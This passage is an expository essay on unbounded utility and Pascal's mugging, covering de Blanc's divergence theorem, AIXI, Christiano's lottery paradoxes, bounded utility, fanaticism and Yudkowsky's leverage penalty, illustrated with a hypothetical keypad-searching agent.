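To see why, suppose some computable f were an exception. Then adding a large enough constant c would make f(j) + c greater than B(j) for every j. By the recursion theorem, some program uses its own number, m, to calculate and output f(m) + c. But that program is one of the first m, so B(m) must be at least f(m) + c, which is a contradiction.

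One of the first j programs outputs B(j), and we can build an environment around it. The environment runs the program, searches for a string of perceptions guaranteed to be worth at least B(j), and shows the agent that string. The search always succeeds because the guaranteed amounts have no upper limit.

Let $P_j$ be the probability of this environment and $U_j$ the agent's utility in it. The prior has a computable lower bound, and the recipe for building the environments is computable too. There is therefore a computable function R(j) that is always at least $1/P_j$. Since B(j) exceeds R(j) for infinitely many j, it follows that for infinitely many j

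$$P_j\,U_j \;\geq\; P_j\,B(j) \;\geq\; P_j\,R(j) \;\geq\; 1.$$

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot settle on a finite value.

Experience doesn't help the agent, because de Blanc makes every environment in the series reproduce the agent's record of observations exactly before it does anything unusual. Bayes' rule multiplies such an environment's weight by 1, because the environment predicted the record with certainty, and divides it by the probability that the whole mixture of hypotheses gave the record. That probability is at most 1, so the weight can't fall. If the mixture gave the record a probability of one fifth, the environment is now five times as probable as it was at the start. Terms that were at least 1 before the agent learned anything are therefore still at least 1.

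The environments in the proof give their payoffs regardless of what the agent does, so the theorem doesn't imply that an agent with unbounded utility will spend its life at the keypad. Keeping its job and walking in circles also have infinite or undefined expected utility, so the agent can't choose among these options by maximising expected utility. A commenter under *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?* says the real problem of Pascal's mugging is that the calculation "nowhere converges", and that paying strangers is a side issue.

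Ignoring what two policies have in common and comparing only their differences doesn't work either, as a small change to the construction shows. Suppose some environments give a payoff only if the agent presses a certain code now, and others only if it goes to work now. Each group includes infinitely many environments whose payoff multiplied by probability is at least 1. The difference in expected payoff between pressing and working is therefore a sum with infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative terms of size at least 1, so it doesn't converge.

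### Refuting promises one at a time

In an online discussion of Hutter's work, one participant concluded that AIXI will eventually escape any finite Pascal's mugging. A larger promise takes longer to overcome, but each failure of the payoff to arrive makes the environment that predicted it less probable. Another participant replied that Hutter's cap on rewards is deliberate, because without it the expected reward can diverge. The cap is still standard, for example in *Quantum AIXI* (2025).

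The first participant was right about any single promise with a deadline, but the agent can't finish testing all such promises. After a thousand failures, it may have eliminated infinitely many hypotheses, but de Blanc's theorem still applies to the rest. If rewards were capped, a small total probability would limit the damage from the surviving hypotheses, but it doesn't when their payoffs have no common limit.

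The first participant also suggested that a huge number should count as complex, which would make a hypothesis that promises it less probable. But the complexity prior depends on the length of the program that computes the number, and the program for 3^^^3 is short, even though writing the number out in full would take more paper than the universe could hold.

As a last resort, the same participant proposed ignoring any hypothesis that has a prior probability but no evidence in its favour. This would make exploration very difficult, since an agent usually has no evidence about a code it hasn't tried. It is also unclear which hypotheses the rule would exclude, because the environments in de Blanc's proof fit everything the agent has observed just as well as the ordinary hypothesis that the keypad is dead does.

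*The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle*, another forum post, proposes that as the probability of a set of futures approaches zero, its contribution to expected utility approaches zero too. This is true for bounded utility, because the contribution can't exceed the probability multiplied by the largest possible utility. But it is false under de Blanc's assumptions, because infinitely many of his environments each contribute at least 1 to expected utility, even though their probabilities approach zero.

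### A challenge to the 2007 theorem

In 2011, a forum post called *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* described an agent whose utility was unbounded but whose expected utility was finite. The agent considered an endless list of possible worlds. World i had a probability of 3/4^i and a payoff of less than 2^i, and utility was equal to the payoff. The expected utility was then less than

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{3}{4^{i}}\cdot 2^{i} \;=\; 3.$$

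The arithmetic is correct, but commenters pointed out that the post's author had chosen which possible worlds to include. The theorem requires the agent to consider every computable function that fits its observations. One commenter took a world from the list and changed its outputs for inputs the agent hadn't tested. The changed world fitted the observations equally well but wasn't on the list. The post's author replied, "I think you're right," and the post now says that the counterexample fails.

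The exchange helped show that the theorem depends on the agent giving some probability to far-fetched hypotheses it cannot rule out, such as one in which the laws of physics hold every day except 21 October 2011. The example would work if the agent could give such hypotheses zero probability.

Another reader suggested dividing each hypothesis's prior probability by the utility the hypothesis promises. A commenter objected that calculating the promised utility means running the hypothesis's program, which may never stop, whereas de Blanc requires a lower bound that a program can always calculate. So the theorem doesn't cover a prior that falls with the size of the payoff in this way.

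A third commenter thought the theorem was easy to oversell because of this same requirement. There must be a figure for every program, including programs that never stop and so don't describe an environment. That description is fair, but the complexity prior easily meets the requirement because you can measure a program's length without running it.

### Christiano's impossibility results

De Blanc's theorems apply to agents with a particular kind of prior. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an argument about an agent's preferences among lotteries without assuming such a prior or a utility function. A lottery is a finite or infinite list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. He showed that no agent can satisfy all of the following conditions.

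- The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- There is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. The agent would always give up a prize for a fair coin flip between the next prize and nothing.
- If a lottery is a mixture of other lotteries, replacing each of them with a better one makes the mixture better.

The contradiction appears with a lottery that gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. A new lottery replaces each prize with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up, and replaces "nothing" with a coin flip between nothing and the first prize. By the second condition, the agent prefers each coin flip to the outcome it replaces, so by the third it must prefer the new lottery to the old one. But the two lotteries are identical, because they give every outcome the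 same probability.

But the new lottery is the same as the old one. The agent now gets the first prize in half of the cases where it used to get nothing, so the first prize still has a probability of 1/4. It gets the second prize in half of the cases where it used to get the first, so the second prize still has a probability of 1/8, and so on. It gets nothing in the remaining half of all cases. The agent therefore prefers a lottery to an identical one, which breaks the first condition.

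Unlimited losses make matters worse. Christiano showed that a weaker version of the third condition is then enough for a contradiction: if every part of a mixture is better than some fixed outcome, the mixture must be better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose a lottery gives a gain of 1 with probability 1/2, a loss of 3 with probability 1/4, a gain of 9 with probability 1/8, a loss of 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

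$$0.5,\quad -0.75,\quad 1.125,\quad -1.6875,\quad \ldots$$

If the agent pairs these terms from the beginning, every pair is negative, so the lottery is worse than nothing. But if it sets the first term aside and pairs the rest, every part is positive, so the lottery is better than nothing. An agent whose keypad might do unlimited good or unlimited harm faces the same ambiguity.

Christiano considered bounded utility the easiest solution. For people who insist on unbounded utilities, he thought the most appealing option was to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. His doubts had begun with practical questions, such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress. He couldn't answer them coherently using a utility that grows in proportion to population.

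Several readers replied that the probabilities are at fault. An agent can have unbounded utilities and still have finite expected utilities if it considers extreme outcomes improbable enough. For example, the expected utility is finite if the probability is divided by three each time the prize doubles. Such an agent's expected utilities stay finite when it mixes finitely many of its lotteries or updates on an observation. But it can't accept every infinite mixture, so it has to reject Christiano's assumption that its preferences cover all lotteries.

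This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help an agent with a complexity prior, which gives some weight to an environment that plays a St Petersburg game. The environment only has to pick a target value at random, with the right probabilities, and search for an outcome worth at least that much. Christiano also answered that his own beliefs about possible worlds seem to diverge in the same way, at least for quantities such as the number of happy people.

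Another way to avoid the contradiction is to treat all infinitely good lotteries as equally good. But an agent that does this must rank a 99 per cent chance of playing a St Petersburg game and a 1 per cent chance of playing it as equally good, even if not playing means a billion years of torture.

### De Blanc's ways out

De Blanc lists four assumptions that one could change, including that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of the families themselves. The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of utility function, but he suspects the argument would extend to some of them.

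A second option is to use a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. He says that this utility has a finite expected value even though it is unbounded. That is true under the sample prior in his paper, which gives each program on a numbered list half the weight of the one before. The usual complexity prior halves the weight only with each extra bit, which leaves very complex sequences with enough weight to make the expected value infinite.

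The agent could also consider fewer environments, as happened by accident in the failed counterexample. But an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it, whatever it observes.

De Blanc thinks the last option, a bounded utility function, may be the simplest. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at a similar restriction while extending AIXI to goals other than reward. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference to it. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, a continuous utility function must also be bounded, because everything after some fixed number of steps changes the utility by less than one unit, and there are only finitely many histories of that length.

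### Ord's infinite values

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, keeps unbounded utilities and changes the number system. Ordinary mathematics has only one positive infinity, so a St Petersburg game, a 50% chance of playing it, and a version with doubled prizes all have the same expected value. Ord uses the *hyperreal numbers*, which include many infinite numbers of different sizes. Each hyperreal is represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. The value of an infinite sum is the hyperreal represented by its running totals, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω.

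Ord values the St Petersburg game by going through the possible utilities 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in order, adding each one multiplied by its probability. The running total rises by one at 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two, so the game is worth log₂(ω), rounded down, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth half as much. The value depends on the order of addition, because adding flip by flip gives ω instead.

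Some infinite sums have no definite sign. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The sum equals either (ω + 1)/2 or −ω/2, depending on a technical choice in constructing the hyperreals. Ord treats whether such a sum is positive as indeterminate.

This would help an explorer with some decisions. It could choose a keypad that is twice as likely as another to hide a St Petersburg game. If two plans had the same chance of reaching the game, it could choose the one that also earns a wage.

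Under Ord's theory, the agent would still test codes instead of working. Suppose the chance that a code leads to a St Petersburg game is one in a trillion. Testing the code is then worth a trillionth of log₂(ω), which is still more than any finite wage. Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical in this way. His best guess is that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand of people, so that they may sometimes choose the lesser option. That permission wouldn't help an agent built to take the most valuable action. Such an agent would even exchange a guaranteed outcome worth log₂(ω) for a ticket to the game, knowing that the ticket will pay only a finite amount.

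With a complexity prior, pressing the code and going to work both have divergent expected utilities, and each new record payoff in the sum can favour either one. If the action that is ahead keeps changing, Ord's method leaves it indeterminate which is better.

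## Does a bound on utility solve the problem?

De Blanc and Christiano both thought the simplest solution might be a bounded utility function, one with finite upper and lower limits. Expected utilities then always converge, because a weighted average can't fall outside those limits, so the agent can compare any two policies.

A bound also limits how much an improbable hypothesis can affect the agent's decision. Suppose utility runs from 0 to M and the agent is certain to lose c units by running a test. If the hypotheses that predict a large payoff from the test have a combined probability of p, they can add at most pM to its expected utility. The agent therefore refuses the test whenever p is below c/M, however large the predicted payoff. If M is a million and c is ten, it refuses whenever p is below 1 in 100,000. A mugger eventually gains little by raising the offer, because the larger prizes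 have hardly more utility than the smaller ones.

The bound has to apply to losses as well as gains. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people, and an agent whose utility was bounded above but not below would still pay him.

### How high is the ceiling?

A bound on utility keeps expected utilities finite, but if the bound is very large, an agent can still spend its life searching for an improbable prize. Suppose an agent with a ten-digit keypad thinks there is a one per cent chance that exactly one code of a certain length works. It could instead earn one unit per step at its job. If the largest possible prize is a billion units, the agent will search through codes of up to six digits, which takes at most ten weeks at one press per second. If the largest possible prize is 10^100 units, it will search through codes of up to 96 digits. There are 10^96 codes of that length, and the universe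 is less than 10^18 seconds old.

The limit on the agent's expected loss is proportional to the range of its possible total utility, so a high bound on utility also weakens that limit. If an ordinary life yields a billion units of utility and the range is 10^100 units, the limit is below a billion only when the improbable hypotheses have a combined probability of less than about one in 10^91.

The size of everyday stakes matters only relative to the whole range of utility, since multiplying every utility by the same factor changes none of the agent's choices. An agent whose utility runs from 0 to 1 would behave like the agent with the 10^100 bound if it valued one step's wages at 10^−100.

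Capping the reward per step, as Hutter does, doesn't guarantee a small range either. An agent that makes a billion decisions per second and gives nearly equal weight to the next thousand years can collect about 3 × 10^19 units of reward, even if each step brings at most one. It would try a million ten-press codes for a very small chance of a better life afterwards. But that search would take only a hundredth of a second, so the waste is tiny compared with everything else the agent could gain. The 96-digit search is worse because the promised reward is far larger than anything in the agent's ordinary life.

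### Do the axioms require a bound?

The usual argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of rationality acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

The best-known theorem of this kind, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, takes probabilities as given and allows unbounded utility, but it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. It therefore doesn't justify valuing a St Petersburg game by summing infinitely many terms. An agent with infinitely many hypotheses about its keypad faces gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes all the time.

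The statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that covers infinite gambles and derives both utilities and probabilities from the agent's preferences. The utility function in this theorem is always bounded. The axiom responsible is roughly that if you prefer one gamble to every possible result of another, you shouldn't rank the first gamble below the second.

An example with two independent St Petersburg games, A and B, whose prizes are in units of utility, shows how this rules out unbounded utility. Whatever prize B yields is finite, so the agent would rather have A, even with 100 units subtracted from its prize. By the axiom, A minus 100 is at least as good as B. But A and B offer the same chances of the same prizes, so B is as good as A, which is clearly better than A minus 100. The agent's preferences therefore contradict each other. Anyone with unbounded utility can be offered a pair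 of games like this.

The philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showed how the contradiction can make an agent lose money. An agent holds a ticket for game A, and a genie offers to reveal how much the game will pay. If the agent listens, then whatever finite amount the genie reveals, the agent will pay 100 dollars to swap its ticket for one to game B. Before it listened, the swap looked like a pure loss of 100 dollars. An agent that foresees this will pay the genie 50 dollars to keep quiet. This is a serious defect in an explorer, because free information should never make a Bayes-optimal agent expect to do worse when it can always ignore the information.

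Defenders of unbounded utility can reply, as they can to Christiano's results, that a suitable prior rules out such gambles, though a complexity prior doesn't. They can also drop Savage's axiom and keep the others, but then nothing guarantees that the utility function ranks infinite gambles correctly.

### Refusing at any price

Alex Mennen argues that people who would refuse the mugger at any stakes already have bounded utility, whatever they say about their values. An agent with unbounded utility would make any given sacrifice for any given nonzero chance of a prize, as long as the prize was large enough.

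The argument works only if the probability stays fixed while the promised payoff grows. An agent can have unbounded utility and still refuse every offer if the probability it assigns to a payoff shrinks as fast as the payoff grows, although Mennen also argues against such priors.

Mennen also disputes the assumption that twice as many good lives are always twice as good. Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives, or take a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 such people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If value is proportional to the number of lives, the gamble is ten times better. Mennen expects almost everyone to refuse it. Neither probability is tiny, so the difficulty of thinking about tiny chances can't explain the refusal.

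This is a good argument against proportional value, but it doesn't establish a bound. If utility grows as the square root of the number of lives, the two options are equally good. If it grows as the logarithm, the safe option is much better. Both functions are unbounded, so a mugger could still exploit an agent with either one by naming a large enough number.

One reader objected that intuitions about large numbers are unreliable. The reader probably wouldn't donate differently if the best charities were ten times as effective, but this hardly proves that the number of lives saved doesn't matter. Mennen replied that there is a specific reason to correct the intuition in that case. A thousand lives and ten thousand lives are both a tiny share of all lives, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. This reason doesn't apply to a choice that determines whether 10^100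 people will exist. It doesn't support a ceiling on utility either, so the case for one still depends on the mugger and the axioms.

### The devil's tickets

An agent with bounded utility has to turn down some offers that look very attractive. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.998. Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you die that night holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

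Every trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a *reckless* theory, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some larger finite payoff at that probability would be better. Under a *timid* theory, a slight fall in probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the payoff, however strictly one defines "slight". Under a *non-transitive* theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

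Expected-utility maximisers with unbounded utility are reckless, and those with bounded utility are timid. Suppose the utility of y extra years is y/(y + 1,000), which is one half at a thousand years and never reaches one. An agent with this utility function accepts the first six trades and refuses the seventh. After six trades it has a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years, and the utility of a million years is so close to the maximum that no finite number of further years could make up for reducing that chance by another 0.1 per cent.

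Stopping there doesn't look foolish, but Beckstead and Thomas look for cases where timidity is harder to accept. Suppose an agent must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads, but adds one second to the misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is already close enough to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and the agent takes the first gamble.

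Another case starts with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new plan would save 10,000 lives instead, except that one time in a hundred it fails and saves only 999, which still seems much better. Repeating the change a thousand times leads to a plan that saves 10^1003 lives when it works and nobody when it fails. A timid theory may rank the final plan no higher than the original. If so, it must reject at least one of the thousand changes, even though each one multiplies the likely benefit by ten and loses at most one life.

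An agent with bounded utility can also let improbable hypotheses drive its choices. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians record an equally happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the records are true, the world's value is already close to the bound, so even a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. Helping just a few people adds more if the conspiracy theory is true, because the past horrors leave the world's value well below the bound. The agent may therefore prefer a plan that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone alive if the records are true.

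An explorer can have the same problem if it believes that its future is already nearly as good as possible. Ordinary improvements then add little utility, so it has reason to concentrate on improbable hypotheses that its situation is much worse than it seems. It no longer pursues ever larger payoffs, but it may spend its time checking for hidden disasters.

A lower bound on utility is harder to justify than an upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of suffering become less bad as they accumulate. With a lower bound, an agent facing a terrible outcome may risk making it vastly worse for a slightly better chance of avoiding it.

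Recklessness has drawbacks too. A reckless agent that prefers infinite payoffs to finite ones will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to a certain finite one. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that such an agent should in practice devote itself entirely to pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value. It can't be completely certain that infinite value is impossible, so it would search for actions where the chances of gaining and losing infinite value don't quite cancel.

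*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to this paradox by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, recommends setting the theory aside when the values are this large, as people have done for most of history. A person can do that, but a program that chooses every action by calculating expected utility needs another rule for those cases.

### In defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. The donor could save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which would have a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. *Fanaticism*, which is nearly the same as recklessness, is the view that the second kind of choice can be right however small the probability,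 if the payoff is large enough. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse.

One of Wilkinson's arguments is that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same number. Bounded utility violates this. With the formula from the devil's tickets, applied to lives instead of years, a 90 per cent chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain. When both payoffs are multiplied by 10,000, the certain option becomes better.

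Diminishing value seems acceptable for money or apples, since the ten-thousandth apple is worth less than the first. Wilkinson objects that a life is worth the same however many others there are. Ord mentions the same drawback, that with a bound, creating another happy life can't always add the same value. The objection is serious for an agent meant to promote total welfare, but much weaker for a keypad agent whose designer chose the reward scale.

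Wilkinson's other main argument is that bounded utility makes choices depend on events that nobody can now affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Suppose an agent can create 1,000 good lives for certain or take an even chance of creating 3,000. With the same formula, the certain option is better if nobody else has ever lived. But if a million good lives have already been lived, the gamble is about 50 per cent better, because the possible totals are close together on an almost straight part of the curve and the gamble has the larger average. The agent would therefore have a new reason to explore, since studying history it can't change could help it decide.

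Even an agent with bounded utility can favour a long shot if it is uncertain enough about how much value exists elsewhere in the universe. Wilkinson's argument relies on *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Maximising expected utility obeys this principle, whether or not utility is bounded, as long as more value always means more utility. A one-in-a-billion chance of a sufficiently large prize can stochastically dominate saving one life for certain if background value has a suitable distribution, with a spread of about a billion lives. An agent that cares about everybody might have this much uncertainty, but one that cares only about its own wages does not.

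Russell and Zachary Goodsell have objected to the argument from Egypt. Russell proved that ignoring everything a choice leaves unaffected is inconsistent with stochastic dominance if a large enough improvement far away can always make up for a loss nearby. Theories that ignore ancient Egypt therefore have difficulties too. Wilkinson answers both critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* and maintains that the argument is sound. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, are among those who still resist the conclusion. A middle position is that a range of attitudes to long shots is rational, and only the most thorough forms of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

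### Who chooses the ceiling?

Even people who accept a bound may find its location arbitrary. Savage's theorem implies that a bound exists but doesn't determine where it is. In the formula above, the number 1,000 determines when the agent stops trading with the devil. If it were 10, the agent would stop after four trades, and if it were a billion, after twelve. Nothing about the value of a year of life gives a reason to choose one of these numbers over the others. For this reason, the philosopher Lara Buchak has worried that bounding utility looks ad hoc.

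The objection is more serious for a theory of what is good than for the design of an agent. A designer can choose the bound based on the sacrifices the agent should be willing to make. If the agent should never give up ten units of utility for a chance below one in a million, limiting its utility to a range of ten million units is enough. The agent will then also ignore real opportunities with smaller probabilities, and the designer has to decide in advance how many of those it is acceptable to miss.

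### A bounded utility function with no best policy

A well-placed bound still doesn't guarantee that the agent has a best course of action. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions and no discounting. The agent is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Taking action 1 at step 2 earns 0.5, and waiting until step 10 earns 0.9. Utility always stays between 0 and 1, but the agent can always earn more by waiting one more step, and if it waits forever it gets nothing.

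This utility function isn't continuous, because the distant future never stops mattering. However long an agent has waited, it can still end up with nothing or with almost 1. A discount factor of 0.99 would restore continuity, because rewards in the distant future would hardly matter. The agent should then act at step 10 or step 11, which are equally good.

Wyeth and Hutter keep AIXI's complexity prior but let its utility be any nonnegative continuous function of the whole history. An optimal policy exists in this setting. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many plans for the next N steps, so at least one is best. As N grows, whatever happens after step N makes less and less difference, and the best finite plans lead to a policy that is optimal for the endless problem.

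The utility function must also assign a value to histories that end, because some programs in the complexity prior stop producing observations. One can treat this as the agent's death. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3.

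One can also treat the silence as ignorance and assume the worst continuation that the rewards allow. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, and the agent reverses its choice. Wyeth and Hutter prove that under this reading, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the optimal value ever more closely from below. They know of no strong argument that a program's silence usually corresponds to death.

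Continuity doesn't limit how large a utility function's range can be. An agent with a continuous utility function that runs from 0 to 10^100 is certain to have a best policy, but that policy may consist of entering 96-digit codes.

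## Can the prior be made to penalise large promises?

A bound on utility limits the value of an improbable hypothesis. The alternative is to leave utility unbounded and assign hypotheses lower probability the larger the payoff they promise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for doing so in a 2007 comment quoted in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. He proposed assuming that a random person's claims of power are only weakly correlated with whether vast numbers of people get hurt. Yudkowsky later called the resulting reduction in probability a *leverage penalty*.

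### One in N

Suppose N people exist and one of them decides what happens to all the others. If you know only that you are one of the N, the chance that you are the decider is 1/N. Similarly, if aliens might come and pick one human at random to rule the Earth, your chance of becoming ruler is the chance that they do, divided by about eight billion.

A mugger who offers to save N people is claiming that you are the decider. The probability that this is true is at most the probability that such a world exists, multiplied by 1/N. When you multiply by the N lives at stake, N cancels:

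$$N \times \frac{P(\text{such a world exists})}{N} = P(\text{such a world exists}).$$

The mugger therefore gains nothing by naming a larger number.

Several people may share responsibility for an event in practice, so *Pascal's Muggle* allows each person's fate to be decided on up to ten occasions, by up to ten people each time. Each person then has at most 100 deciders, and N people have at most 100N, counting repeats. Anyone who decides the fate of X people is counted X times, so at most 100N/X people can be in that position. The chance of being one of them is at most 100/X, and the factor of 100 hardly matters when X is 3^^^3.

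The counting requires a finite population because in an infinite one, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out, everyone could affect X other people. Yudkowsky answered that if the difficulty arises only with infinity, perhaps infinity is the problem.

### The Muggle who can't be convinced

The penalty can make a person impossible to persuade. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Muggle. In his example, a mugger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol of zeros). The Muggle puts the probability at one in a googolplex and refuses. He still refuses after the mugger tears a hole in the sky and shows an image of himself beside the button that would save everyone.

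This is correct by the Muggle's own rule. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, so reaching even odds from one in a googolplex takes about 3.3 googol bits. A person whose eyes take in a megabit per second receives about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. Long before the evidence was strong enough, a hallucination caused by neurons accidentally rearranging themselves would be a more likely explanation for it than the hypothesis.

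The Muggle also has to reject well-supported physics. In Yudkowsky's example, a colleague finds simple equations that fit every measurement of dark energy. If they are right, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying civilisation, so they would have enormous leverage over the future. The Muggle therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

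Numbers on the scale of the visible universe cause no such difficulty. Suppose the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life, all dependent on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived up to now. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10^−68, which takes only about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around the room provides enough, because hardly anyone in that future would have the experience of living on the early Earth. The prior probability of being one of the 10,000 people who do most to save the future is lower by a further factor of ten million, or 23 bits.

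*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that, under the penalty, we would start by giving humanity perhaps one chance in a trillion of affecting global warming. This starting point does little harm, since 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it.

These replies assume that the experiences are rare. If each early human has 10^20 simulated counterparts who see the same things, a person looking around the room is probably one of the counterparts and has much less leverage. Yudkowsky's general rule is that, in a coherent view of the universe, your experiences must be at least as rare as your leverage. No human experience could be rare enough to match leverage over 3^^^3 people, because in a world that large, far more people would hallucinate a hole in the sky than would actually have that leverage.

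### Paying for evidence

A person who accepts the penalty may still pay the mugger without believing him. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3^^^3 lives, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is honest. The penalty sets the prior probability that he is honest at 1/3^^^3, and the hole raises it to 10^9/3^^^3. Paying him five dollars then saves a billion lives in expectation. A promise of 3^^^4 lives would give the same result, because the penalty grows with the promise, but evidence twice as strong would double the expected number of lives saved.

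So the amount a person will pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. Yudkowsky found this less stupid than the Muggle's behaviour, but was nervous about someone handing over money while almost perfectly certain that it would do no good.

A prior that penalises promises in proportion to their size also has a problem before any evidence arrives. A 1/3^^^3 chance of saving 3^^^3 lives is worth one expected life, which is worth far more than the five dollars the mugger asks for. The mugger might also agree to save only 3^^^3/500 lives for a penny. The probability of that is 500/3^^^3, so a penny also buys one expected life.

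If the agent considers every possible promise, its calculation breaks down again. Promises of N lives, N + 1 lives and so on each add one expected life, so the sum is infinite. The probabilities, 1/N + 1/(N + 1) + …, also add up to more than 1. A complexity prior keeps the total probability from exceeding 1, but the expected number of lives can still be infinite because payoffs can grow faster than the prior's probabilities shrink, as de Blanc proved.

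Yudkowsky therefore combined the two penalties. A hypothesis with a shortest program of L bits, on which the agent decides the fate of N people, gets a weight of about

$$\frac{2^{-L}}{N}.$$

With this penalty, a program of L bits contributes about 2^(−L) expected lives. If the programs are written in a prefix-free code, these contributions sum to at most 1, so the total is finite. The mugger also needs stronger evidence. Suppose his story takes 100 bits to describe, and he opens a hole in the sky that favours the story by a billion to one. His offer is still worth less than a billion-billionth of a life.

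A complexity prior makes most huge numbers very improbable, since probabilities have to add up to 1, but it does not contain a leverage penalty, because a few huge numbers, including 3^^^3, have short programs and keep a substantial weight. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* suggests that these numbers have short programs because of our particular mathematical language, and that 3^^^^3 would have a complexity of about 3^^^^3 if one averaged over all languages. This is doubtful, because any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other by means of a translator of fixed length. A language in which 3^^^^3 needs such a long program would need a translator about as long to imitate ours.

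A penalty in the prior should also correspond to something in the world. Yudkowsky's best guess was that every computable universe exists, that simpler ones have a larger share of reality, and that each universe divides its share among its contents. An inhabitant of a universe with N inhabitants would then be 1/N as real as the universe. He called this share "magical reality fluid" to make clear that he was confused about it.

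### Does anyone believe the number?

Mennen, who thinks that people refuse the mugger because their utility is bounded, doubts that anybody really assigns a probability of 1/3^^^3. Suppose the mugger has provided overwhelming evidence and then adds, "If I was telling the truth about those lives, X is also true," where X is an unlikely claim about ordinary matters. Most people would think they had learned something about X, and might accept good odds if they later had the chance to bet on it with somebody else. The leverage penalty implies that they have learned nothing, because the tip depends on a claim that, under the penalty, is still almost certainly false.

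A defender could reply that the Muggle accepts the mugger's strange powers and doubts only that he will save a googolplex people. Someone who can open the sky may well know about X. That would justify some bets, but they would rest on the mugger's powers, whereas Mennen thinks people would bet because of what he said about the lives.

Yudkowsky would probably take the bet too. If the sky opened, he says, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign a probability as tiny as 1/3^^^3 in the first place, rather than update to a slightly less tiny number. He calls this revision a "super-update". A well-calibrated reasoner should hardly ever see strong evidence for something it considered that improbable.

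Mennen objects that anyone who expects to make a super-update should already have a higher probability. Suppose you think there is a 10^−12 chance of seeing the hole in the sky, and that if you saw it you would give the mugger one chance in a thousand. Your present probability that he is honest must then be at least

$$10^{-12} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-15}.$$

Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent and blames limited computing power, since nobody can work out all the consequences of their beliefs in advance. For example, you might give a theorem a probability of 50 per cent, then raise it to 90 per cent when you hear of a lemma that obviously implies it. Mennen answers that you only have to think of the lemma to revise your probability, whereas Yudkowsky refuses to revise his until he has seen the hole in the sky, even if he has already thought about it.

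Yudkowsky also argues that many hypotheses must have minute probabilities because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But by his own generous estimate, the strongest evidence a brain could receive in a century has a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) to one. Mennen infers that a person can consider far fewer than 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses, so none of them needs a probability as low as 1/3^^^3.

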